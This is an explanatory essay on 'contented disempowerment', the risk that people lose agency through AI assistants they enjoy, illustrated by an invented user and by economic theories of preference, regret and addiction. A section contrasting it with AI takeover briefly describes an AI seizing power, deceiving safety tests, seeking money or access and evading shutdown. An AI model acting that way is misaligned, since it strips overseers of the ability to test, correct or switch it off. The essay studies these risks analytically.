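# Contented disempowerment: losing control through AI services people enjoy

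## Coercive takeover and loss of control through services people like

Contented disempowerment is a risk scenario for artificial intelligence (AI) in which people lose influence over their own lives, and over the institutions they live under, through services they choose and enjoy. Because they like these services, few of them object. Their agency shrinks, meaning they become less able to form their own aims and act on them effectively. People hand over tasks and decisions a few at a time because the service does them well, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe a machine or a tyrant overpowers them.

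Ruth, an invented user, first asks an AI assistant to draft a complaint to her landlord and a birthday note, and soon it drafts most of her messages. The drafts are politer than her own and save her time, and after some months she stops editing them. Next the assistant plans her evenings, using its record of which friends are free and what she liked last time, and the evenings go well. When she quarrels with her sister over who should look after their father, she pastes in the whole exchange and asks who is right and what to write back. The assistant's draft reply ends the quarrel. Ruth is pleased at every step. Three years later, she finds it hard to write to her sister without help, and she can't easily say which of her recent evenings she would have chosen herself.

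Parts of this are already happening. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, quotes a user of the companion chatbot Replika on making choices with it: "Often we decide together, from the more trivial to complex problems." He also reports that the head of the dating company Bumble has been exploring chatbots that would date one another to find out whether their users are compatible.

Ruth still presses "send", but keeping the final choice over something an AI has drafted does not by itself establish control over the action, according to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people direct language models. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes four levels of control using a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe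 place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because the passenger could use a workout. Ruth's first messages were close to explicit control, but by the time of the quarrel she had asked the assistant to judge what a good outcome would be, which is close to delegated control.

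### Three claims

The scenario combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People choose each step and enjoy it.
- The sum of the steps departs from their considered interests, that is, from what they would want for themselves when informed, calm and free to reflect.
- The result is hard to reverse and, at scale, removes a society's ability to steer.

Any of these can hold without the others. People chose washing machines and enjoy them, and hardly anyone would want the washboard back after thinking it over. If Ruth would, on reflection, regret her reliance but could drop it within a week, she has an ordinary bad habit. A society might also lose the ability to steer while its members go on approving. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing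 under benevolent AI management. It warns of an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. Much of the argument therefore depends on the claim about considered interests, which is hard to test because Ruth's enjoyment is not evidence for or against it.

The claim about reversal comes in stronger and weaker forms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing effective influence and never again having a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence and temporary delegation do not meet this definition, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. The paper also allows that each decision could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the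 judgements of 272 experts, uses a much weaker standard. Its category "loss of human agency and autonomy" includes people who delegate key decisions and end up feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled". Ruth may already meet this weaker standard, but she is far from meeting the stronger one, and evidence that many people resemble her would not show that a society had met it.

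### How it differs from a seizure of power

The better-known scenarios involve an opponent. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell thinks Turing had in mind machines that pursue fixed objectives at odds with human benefit. People would have given the machines those objectives, and the machines would act pre-emptively to make sure they achieved them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes that route and two others. A group of humans could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI could make the world too complex for people to understand well enough to shape.

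Bales also distinguishes kinds of disempowerment by what people lose. Domination, a term from republican political theory, means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does; Bales counts it as disempowerment where the power is illegitimate. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a flourishing life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. Ruth has plenty of food and friends, but the company behind her assistant could change its advice tomorrow without asking her, so domination is the kind that applies to her soonest. In a footnote, Bales discusses a case even closer to hers, in which AI systems influence civilisation by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He declines to call this disenfranchisement but says it raises similar issues.

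Contented disempowerment requires less powerful AI than coercive takeover, but it also requires people to keep going along with it for years when they could stop. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment by takeover require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when their skills fade after long use of AI assistance, or when an organisation cuts staff because it wrongly believes AI can replace them.

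| | AI system seizes power | Human group rules by means of AI | Contented disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An AI system with aims that people do not share | A government faction, an army or a company's leaders | Users, firms and public bodies, each for ordinary reasons |
| Do the victims notice? | Yes, at the latest when they try to stop it | Yes, though some may approve | Mostly not; they see a service that works |
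| What would count as a warning | Deception in safety tests, attempts to gain money or access, evasion of shutdown | Secret control over AI systems, attacks on courts and elections | Fading skills, users who on reflection regret the pattern, institutions that nobody can run without AI |
| Which defences apply | Testing, containment, monitoring, the means to switch systems off | Divided powers, law, limits on who may command the systems | Better-designed services, continued practice at deciding, institutions able to reverse a handover |

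Coercive takeover and loss of control through services people like can overlap. One of the 272 experts in the study imagines people delegating decisions to the same few tools, owned by the top two AI companies, whose de facto influence grows as their users get worse at thinking critically. The companies gain this influence without seizing it, but an owner with worse intentions would inherit it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, gradual disempowerment, in which competition leads firms and governments to rely on AI instead of people, whether or not anyone enjoys the result.

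### Why nobody raises the alarm

The victims of a seizure of power raise the alarm themselves, because they lose something against their will and know roughly who took it. Ruth has no such reason to object. She feels the benefit of each handover the same evening, while the practice she loses at writing or choosing is slight and spread over years. She also has no one to blame, since the assistant did what she asked.

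*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) offers a theory of why people overlook what they lose. It treats autonomy as something people trade away in each exchange with an AI system, where the user gets an answer but exercises the relevant skill a little less. The trade is silent because no one discloses it, and the user neither notices it in proportion to its size nor consents to it as deliberately as people do when they sign over other important powers. This is a model, not a measurement, but it identifies a difficulty peculiar to the scenario, because the skill that fades may be the one a person needs to notice the loss. Ruth, for example, needs some practice at handling her sister to judge how well the assistant does it.

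Some users do complain, however. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how far AI assistants support human agency, cites social media feeds, which operators tune for engagement (time spent, clicks, return visits) and which lead people to scroll for longer than they intended. People call this "doomscrolling" and admit to doing it themselves. They can notice the problem and complain about it even while they keep going back. Such complaints are weak evidence of harm, but they suggest that people are not always content with the services they keep using, and that researchers can learn something by asking them about their use when they are away from the screen.

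### The history of the idea

In an 1840 passage of *Democracy In America*, Tocqueville argued that the oppression democratic nations had to fear would come from rulers who acted as guardians rather than tyrants. He pictured an immense power, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", over a crowd of people busy with small pleasures. It would resemble a parent's authority, except that it would keep people children instead of preparing them to grow up. A newer translation in Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume* describes this power as softening, bending and directing wills without breaking them.

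Tocqueville mainly adds a causal mechanism for how private reliance makes people less able to govern themselves. He thought freedom was, if anything, more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because interference in small matters happens every day and touches everyone. It "does not drive men to resistance", but it wears them down until they give up exercising their will. People who have lost the habit of running their own affairs then choose their rulers badly, so elections continue but no longer work. This argument already includes the claim about reversal. His remedies were local elected bodies, voluntary associations, a free press and the courts. His account fits AI services imperfectly, because he was writing about a state that lays down rules and exacts obedience, whereas Ruth can close the app.

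Later writers gave the guardian's role to machines. *HumanAgencyBench* traces the fear of losing control to machines back to Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that they would come to dominate humans as humans had dominated animals. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people submit without a struggle. They live in underground rooms where the Machine supplies food, music, company and beds, and they serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each person knows one part of the Machine, and nobody alive understands the whole. When the authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, a few lecturers complain and then give in. When the music develops gasping sighs and the bathwater starts to stink, people complain bitterly and then get used to it. Their complaints go to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which eventually admits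 that the Mending Apparatus needs mending.

In Forster's story, the loss of control becomes irreversible in two ways that Tocqueville doesn't describe. The knowledge needed to repair the system dies out, and people give up their means of leaving at a time when they have no wish to leave. Forster also has no ruler directing the changes. The Central Committee announces each one, but the narrator thinks it is no more the cause than kings were the cause of war.

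Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) depicts a population conditioned to like its place. In an October 1949 letter to George Orwell, reprinted in Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world*, Huxley predicted that the world's rulers would find infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis more efficient than clubs and prisons, and could satisfy their lust for power by "suggesting people into loving their servitude". The people in the novel are as content as Ruth, but their rulers made them so on purpose, so the case belongs in the table's middle column. It also shows that an observer cannot tell from contentment alone which scenario is under way.

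With AI the worry became more specific. Stuart Russell, who takes machine takeover seriously, treats what he calls enfeeblement as a separate disaster. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, which they had to do to keep society running. Once machines do the work, that reason disappears. He doubts that curiosity would keep people learning, because he sees scientific curiosity as itself a product of thousands of years of culture and thinks people adapt to almost any life their society arranges for them. His argument extends the scenario across generations, since a child who grows up with the assistant, unlike Ruth, has no memory of writing letters without it. Russell says he has no solution.

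In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the optimistic argument that advanced AI could consist of many services, each developed for a bounded task, rather than a single agent with its own goals. He argues that this would make many takeover risks easier to manage, then lists the risks that remain. He suggests using AI services to develop safe agents as a response to dangerous ones, and using AI-enabled detection and defence against malicious users. Section 14.7 covers "seductive and addictive applications", services that harm people who nevertheless welcome them. His examples are games that AI makes more addictive, comfortable filter bubbles, and message channels that operators optimise for appeal without regard to truth. He expects "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm", but proposes no remedy for this risk. He writes that limiting such services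 raises "potentially intractable questions at the interface of values and policy".

Drexler's section is a single paragraph and contains no data. It matters because it appears in a report whose main proposal is meant to make AI safer. If Drexler is right, a world could avoid rogue agents and still have this problem. One possible cause, given in a heading elsewhere in the report, is that competitive pressures may favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

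Krook's paper goes further by imagining an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. This AI is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of human tasks independently. Krook assumes that autonomy is so valuable that no reward can compensate for its loss, and that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. He also assumes that people will hand over decisions until making their own becomes illogical because the results are worse, and that institutions will then come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones. This creates a catch-22, in which a person can insist on choosing and do worse, or submit and become what Krook calls a "happy slave". Meanwhile, skills such as critical thinking decay, which makes submission more sensible each year.

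He considers the objection that outsourcing is often a good thing. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. He responds with the example of a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a wet Sunday night. That is a real loss, but the car is then no longer a service its owner enjoys, and the owner would presumably object.

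Krook's historical comparisons have the same weakness. American slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were happy, and Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, to show that they were not. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, in which a court gives someone else control of a person's affairs, and told the judge that she wanted her life back. Neither Douglass nor Spears had chosen their situation or was content with it. The comparisons give good reason to distrust an onlooker's claim that somebody is happy, but they have little bearing on a person who chose each step and really is pleased. For that person, the argument depends on the assumption that nothing can make up for lost autonomy. Philosophers dispute whether a benevolent master wrongs a contented subject, but Krook takes the answer as given.

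### Randomised experiments and effect sizes

Thought experiments and novels cannot show whether real users end up worse off, and neither can comparing heavy users with light users. Krook notes that daily use of ChatGPT is correlated with worse outcomes, but that this does not prove causation, because people who are already isolated are likely to use it more.

A randomised experiment deals with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people with assistants like Ruth's and toss a coin for each to decide whether they give up the assistant for four weeks or keep using it. Because only the coin determines who is in which group, the groups should start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, giving up the assistant caused the difference. A trial like this, in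 which randomly chosen users go without a service for a set period, is called a deactivation experiment.

Studies measure their results on different scales, such as a ten-point happiness rating or a loneliness questionnaire. To compare them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size:

effect size = (average of the group that gave up the service − average of the group that kept it) ÷ standard deviation

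The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread around the average. If life-satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and people who gave up their assistants score 0.2 points higher, the effect size is 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. By a common convention in psychology, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

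Each estimate also has a margin of error. With 500 people in each group, an estimated effect of 0.1 is compatible with a true effect from about −0.02 to 0.22, which includes zero. With 5,000 in each group, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.14. An average effect of 0.1 could mean that everyone gains slightly, or that a few people gain a great deal and the rest gain nothing.

Experiments of this kind can show whether users feel better or worse without a service, and whether they go back to it when the trial ends. They are much less informative about whole societies. If Ruth gives up her AI assistant for a month while her sister, her friends and her employer keep theirs, the trial measures the effect of one person leaving. It cannot show what would happen if everyone gave up their assistants, or whether everyone would still be able to.

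## How to tell whether a choice reflects a person's considered interests

Even a clear effect on Ruth's mood would not show whether her reliance on the assistant goes against her considered interests, because she may knowingly accept a worse mood for something else she values. Economists and philosophers have studied for decades how to identify such interests, mostly using examples about snacks, lotteries and drugs.

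The traditional answer in economics is revealed preference, the view that what people choose shows what is good for them. On this view, Ruth is better off with the assistant because she lets it write her messages when she could write them herself. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish a version in which Ruth's choices reveal her objectives from one in which economists take guidance from her choices simply because they are hers, whether or not they reveal anything. Neither version requires anyone to guess what Ruth is thinking or allows anyone to overrule her.

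People's choices conflict, which makes it hard to tell which ones reflect their considered interests. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) reports that people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. Irrelevant details also affect what people choose. In one experiment the paper describes, people heard an annoying noise and then considered whether they would hear it again for a sum based on the first three digits of their social security number (356 became $3.56). They then named the lowest payment they would accept. People with above-median numbers asked for 60% more than the rest, although they knew where the sum came from. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12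 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. These results don't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

### Sugden's defence of unstable choices

One response is to respect only considered preferences, which Sugden defines as preferences that are coherent and remain stable under experience and reflection. He calls their existence "merely a contested hypothesis" and argues that preferences that don't meet this definition also deserve respect. He imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty, and after wavering he buys one. If the shop had put the cans on a lower shelf, he would have left without one. Even on reflection, he values being able to act on that passing want.

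His model of a man called Joe shows how far he is willing to take this. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and avoids it when he is happy, and he cannot predict his next mood, which is equally likely to be either. He can buy a lottery ticket for £11, with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and he may later sell it back for £9. Unhappy Joe scores the outcomes as 0 for not buying, 2 for buying and keeping the ticket, and −1 for buying and selling it. He knows he will sell if his mood improves, so for him buying is worth

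0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

This is more than 0, so he buys. Half the time he then cheers up and sells, losing £2 for nothing. A planner could prevent the loss by banning either the purchase or the sale. Whatever weight the planner gave each mood, at least one of the bans would score higher than leaving Joe free. Sugden still defends leaving him free, because Joe wanted to make each trade when he made it, and he can regard both choices as his own while admitting what they cost him.

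Infante and colleagues use this to argue against planners who claim to know people's "true" preferences. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has all four of those abilities. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but no rule of reasoning determines how he should weigh one against the other. He could therefore also take the more prominent item without making an error, in which case Joe has no hidden preference for the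 planner to discover.

Some economists reply that paternalism is unavoidable because somebody has to decide between conflicting preferences. Sugden disputes this in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (2008), arguing that markets operate on a principle that is not paternalistic. In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (2018), he adds that entrepreneurs do not respond to the preferences people hold as planners of their own lives, and he considers it a merit of markets that they serve what people choose in the moment. On this view, a company that fits its assistant to what Ruth wants at eleven at night would be serving her well.

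The argument is persuasive about cake but weaker about Ruth. Joe loses £2 and can choose just as freely next week, whereas Ruth's choices accumulate and she loses practice at writing and deciding. If the opportunity to act on one's wants is what matters, a service that leaves her able to do fewer things without it has a drawback even by Sugden's standard. He also allows exceptions. Someone who enjoys alcohol and knows that it impairs judgement might support laws that restrict serious long-term decisions made while drunk. Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for energy because the tariffs are complicated are making a mistake. Researchers look for such exceptions with four tests: choices made in advance, demand for commitment devices, later regret, and endorsement on reflection.

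### Advance choices and commitment devices

Suppose that on Sunday Ruth decides to answer her sister herself on Wednesday, but on Wednesday evening she pastes the conversation into the assistant. There are two ways to explain her conflicting choices. The more natural explanation is that on Wednesday she gave in to a temptation she would not have endorsed in advance. The other is that on Sunday she may have forgotten how wretched it is to write that message. Bernheim and Rangel describe the general disagreement. Some people trust the earlier choice because nothing nearby is triggering a lapse of self-control, while others think that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", they write.

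A person's passing state can affect a choice even when they make it well in advance. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than workers who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Their hunger when choosing seems to have affected what they picked for the following week, which is an example of projection bias.

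A person's request for a commitment device may not settle which of her choices reflects her considered interests. If Ruth asks for a lock that keeps the assistant out of conversations with her sister, she is siding with her Sunday plan against her Wednesday choice, and the amount she would pay for the lock shows how much she minds. Economists have measured this kind of demand for limits on phone screen time. But Ruth has to choose the lock before Wednesday, which, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, makes it one more choice at a distance, open to the same doubts as her original plan. Asking her to choose between the lock and the freedom to do without it only adds another such choice, and this could go on indefinitely. Joe would like to block the sale in one mood and the purchase in the other, so his request for a lock may show only which mood he was in when he asked.

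A lack of demand for locks is even harder to interpret. People who turn one down may be content, may wrongly expect to manage without it, or may fear that it will block something on the one evening they badly need it.

### Regret

By the time Ruth regrets a choice, she knows what it led to, which she didn't know on Sunday. But an observer has only her statement. Bernheim and Rangel give weight to statements in which a person calls a choice a mistake because she overlooked or misunderstood some information. An outsider can check whether she did. Regret about how things turned out is weaker evidence, since a sensible decision can end badly. Researchers have looked for both kinds of statement in real conversations with AI assistants.

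The way a researcher asks about regret can also produce some of it. Infante and colleagues note that people judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever has their attention, and a survey about chatbot use draws their attention to it. The absence of regret also proves little, because people don't regret losses they haven't noticed. Even when they do notice a loss, they may not disown the choices that led to it, as Joe's case shows.

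### Endorsement on reflection

People can also have wants about their own wants. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls the desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, a first-order desire. A desire to have or not to have such a desire is second-order. He focuses mainly on second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

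He illustrates this with three drug addicts, each with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is "altogether delighted with his condition", and if the craving faded he would take steps to renew it. He would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving, so his will is not free. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he has no preference about whether the craving moves him to act.

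The three men all take the same drug, so their behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them, but asking which desires they want to have would. Ruth's attitude to her birthday notes is close to the wanton's, because she has never thought to ask whether she wants to be someone who leaves them to an assistant.

The answers can mislead, however. Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought. One could also ask whether Ruth endorses her second-order wants, whether she endorses that endorsement, and so on. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment ends the series, though an observer may find it hard to tell a decisive person from one who has stopped thinking. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a more serious objection, raised by Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she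 did not feel that way. On reflection she sides with obedience, yet her reluctance seems more her own than her considered verdict does.

### Ruth's results on the four tests

Suppose a researcher applies all four tests to three things Ruth uses the assistant for, and gets these results:

| | Routine messages | Planned evenings | The quarrel with her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in advance | Uses the assistant, as she planned to | Uses the assistant, as she planned to | Plans to write herself, then uses the assistant |
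| Commitment device | Declines a lock | Asks it to leave Saturdays blank | Declines a lock, in case the next quarrel is worse |
| Later regret | Yes, when she cannot write a eulogy for her aunt without help | None; the evenings went well | None; the quarrel ended |
| Endorsement on reflection | Has never thought about it | Likes being someone who doesn't fuss over plans | Wishes she wanted to write to her sister herself |

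Each use passes some tests and fails at least one. The company behind the assistant could truthfully report that Ruth turned down a lock and has no regrets about the quarrel, while a critic could truthfully report that she had planned to write to her sister herself and wishes she had wanted to. Counting the tests passed would not settle whether a use reflects her considered interests, because the tests measure different things and none overrides the others.

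### Discounting only mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose a method that doesn't require choosing one test over the others. They start by counting every choice a person makes. Option x is unambiguously better for her than option y if, roughly, she never chooses y when x is available. If her choice between them varies with the time of day or with how someone presents the options, the method leaves the two unranked. So far, then, it doesn't settle Ruth's quarrel.

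The ranking becomes more precise only if an analyst excludes some choices. Under their main proposal, excluding a choice requires evidence that the person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, wrongly predicted the consequences, or learned from experience more slowly than she could have. Their example is American visitors to Britain, many of whom are injured or killed because they look left before stepping into the road while the traffic comes from the right. An analyst can exclude those choices without claiming any deep knowledge of what tourists want. They define a mistake as a choice that someone makes in suspect conditions and that conflicts with her choices in sound conditions.

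Evidence that the conditions were suspect has to come from outside the choices. It could be a brain scan, a simple test of the person's knowledge, or her own account of what she missed. For addiction, they cite neuroscience showing that repeated use disrupts the brain system that forecasts rewards from cues. They therefore discount choices addicts make in the presence of those cues and rely on choices made elsewhere, including advance commitments. Similar evidence about Ruth's Wednesday evenings would be a reason to side with her Sunday plan. Infante and colleagues, who distrust most attempts of this kind, allow that such a model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more sceptical when economists apply it to everyday inconsistency.

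Ruth's most likely mistake is a wrong prediction about what she would still be able to do. Perhaps she believed that she could go back to writing her own letters whenever she liked, and the eulogy showed that she could not. In that case, she spent three years making choices based on a false belief about their consequences. She might still have made the same choices had she known. To find out, someone would have to tell her and see what she does next.

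Bernheim and Rangel's method catches errors about the options, but a service might leave Ruth's beliefs accurate and change what she wants.

### When the standard of judgement has changed too

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to what is available. His essay *Sour grapes* describes the problem they create for judging an arrangement by whether it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. In a preface to Elster's book, Richard Holton describes the extreme case, in which wants adapt without limit and so will be satisfied whatever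 anyone does.

Unlike the fox who can't reach the grapes, Ruth can still write letters at first. But her skill fades, writing becomes unpleasant, and after five years she says that letters to her sister were always a chore. If she took the four tests again, she would pass them all, including the ones she used to fail. Her plan on Sunday would match her choice on Wednesday, she would want no lock, she would regret nothing, and on reflection she would gladly endorse her reliance, as the willing addict endorses his craving. Whether AI assistants shift what their users want is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how companies train them. If they do, passing all four tests could mean either that the service suits Ruth or that it has changed her standards.

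Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted to a drug, and says that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking it. He may be right, but their responsibility is no reason to think that the addiction is in the addict's interests.

Adaptation is not always a fault. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Colburn accepts the contrast but finds that Elster never manages to explain it. Elster can't object to adaptive preferences just because they form unconsciously, since desires for food and sleep usually do too. Nor can he rely on people's approval of their own preferences, because of cases like Friedman's obedient wife. Colburn's own answer is covert influence, where a person's preference has an explanation that she is necessarily unaware of. The fox could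 hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he knew he did so only because they were out of reach. This suggests telling a person how she came to want something and seeing whether she still wants it, a check that works even after her standards have changed.

Two other sources of evidence do not depend on Ruth's current standards. The first is a record of what she wanted before she started using the service. Her earlier preferences are not automatically better, since an adult who has learned to love chess need not defer to the child who found it boring. A child who grows up with an assistant has no earlier preferences to compare. The second source is what she chooses after some time without the service. Time away can distort her judgement in the opposite direction, because someone who has given up an assistant may decide it was never much good. But the two sources fail for different reasons,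 so when they agree, they are stronger evidence than four answers from a satisfied user.

### A working criterion

The most defensible criterion adopts Bernheim and Rangel's definition of a mistake and adds the case of the addict who keeps trying to quit, along with some protection against shifted standards. Reliance on a service departs from a person's considered interests when both of these conditions hold:

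- Evidence other than an onlooker's disapproval shows that she uses it because of a mistake about what it does or costs, or because of a temptation that she has repeatedly tried and failed to resist.
- She rejects the pattern of use once she knows the facts, knows how her liking for the service came about, and has spent some time away from it.

If only one condition holds, the question is unresolved and her choice stands. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule her, as Sugden would want. The criterion applies to patterns of use rather than single evenings, so it doesn't cover his example of the cold drink.

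Ruth's choice to have AI write her routine messages meets the first condition, because she was wrong about what she could still write. It would meet the second if she wrote her own for a month and then decided to keep writing them herself. Her choice to have her evenings planned meets neither condition, and she only needs to keep her Saturdays unplanned. The quarrel with her sister remains an undecided case unless she repeatedly resolves to write to her sister and fails to do it.

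The criterion will miss people whose wants have changed so much that neither the facts nor time away makes any difference to them. No further test of such a person's wants can show whether something has still gone wrong for her, because that depends on what is valuable. For everyone else, the most useful studies inform people, give them time away and then let them choose. Deactivation experiments provide the time away, so what people do when one ends is better evidence than the satisfaction of users who never stopped.

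## Habit, temptation and the economics of addiction

The more Ruth uses her assistant, the more she wants to use it. Economists define addiction more precisely than most people do, and under their best-known theory a sensible person might plan to become addicted. Many people, though, would call Ruth's habit an addiction and conclude that something has gone wrong.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

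Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call someone potentially addicted to a thing if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. By this definition, people can be addicted to work, music, jogging and religion as well as to heroin. The accumulated effect of past use, which Becker and Murphy call consumption capital and later economists call the habit stock, raises the desire to use the thing now.

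A habit is beneficial if a larger stock of past consumption makes a person happier or better paid in future, and harmful if it does the opposite. Becker and Murphy assume she takes this into account. For a rational smoker, the full price of a cigarette is what the shop charges plus the money value of the harm it will do her later, and she smokes if the cigarette is worth that much to her. "Rational" means only that she follows a consistent plan, which may give the distant future very little weight.

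Becker and Murphy argue that their theory explains behaviour that seems unplanned. A strong habit has a tipping point. Someone whose stock of past consumption is slightly above it consumes more and more until she settles at a high level, while someone slightly below it consumes less and less until she stops. A divorce or the loss of a job can push a person above the tipping point. Quitting abruptly also makes sense in the theory, because it trades a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

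On this theory, Ruth's growing use could be part of a good plan. She has learned which instructions work, and the assistant has a longer record of what she and her friends like, so the evenings it plans keep getting better. But her use would also grow if she were losing the ability to write without help. Her rising use therefore doesn't show which is happening, and habit alone is not evidence of harm.

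### Self-control problems

In 2001, Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, replied that people who plan ahead don't always keep to their plans. They first checked whether smokers look ahead. US states often vote to raise cigarette taxes some months before the increase takes effect. Gruber and Köszegi measured smoking during this gap using birth records, which have included mothers' smoking since 1989. Women smoked less once their state had announced the increase, even though cigarettes still cost the same. So smokers do look ahead, as the theory of rational addiction predicts.

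Many smokers expect to quit but don't. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked. 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to stop were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74%) as those who expected to continue (72%). More than half of all serious attempts to quit fail within a week. It seems implausible that these smokers are experimenting to find a method that works, as a defender of rational addiction could argue, because they would have to be learning very slowly.

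Smokers also look for ways to restrain themselves. A quitting aid, such as nicotine gum, makes not smoking less unpleasant, and a person with consistent plans might well buy some. A commitment device instead makes smoking less attractive. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Someone who trusted herself to follow her plan would have no reason to do that.

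Gruber and Köszegi keep the habit from the earlier theory but change how people weigh the future. At any moment, a person tries to maximise

U(now) + β[δU(next period) + δ²U(the period after) + …]

where U is her satisfaction in a period, δ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, she is the consistent planner of 1988. If β is less than 1, she decides on Sunday not to smoke on Wednesday and then, on Wednesday, smokes.

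Their price data could not show which theory was right, since both predict that smokers will cut down before a tax rises. But the theories imply very different taxes. If smokers carry out consistent plans, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they don't, it should also reflect the harm they do to their future selves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at about $30 a pack, around 100 times the harm to others. They conclude that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than the theory of rational addiction implies.

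### A model of habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, apply these ideas to phone apps. In their model, the habit stock builds up as follows:

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is how much a person uses the apps in period t, and s(t) is the stock she brings into that period. The number ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of the old stock and the new use that carries over to the next period.

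The value she gets from using the apps depends on the stock:

u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

The basic appeal of the apps is ξ, and p is their price, which is usually zero. Because η is negative, each extra minute is worth less than the one before. The term ζxs represents habit, since the larger her stock, the more she gets out of another minute. The term φs is the stock's effect, good or bad, on her well-being whatever she does today.

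In advance, she judges her use by u alone, but at the moment of use she chooses as if its value were u + γx, where γ is temptation. She may underestimate this temptation. If she expects none, she will see no point in a commitment device.

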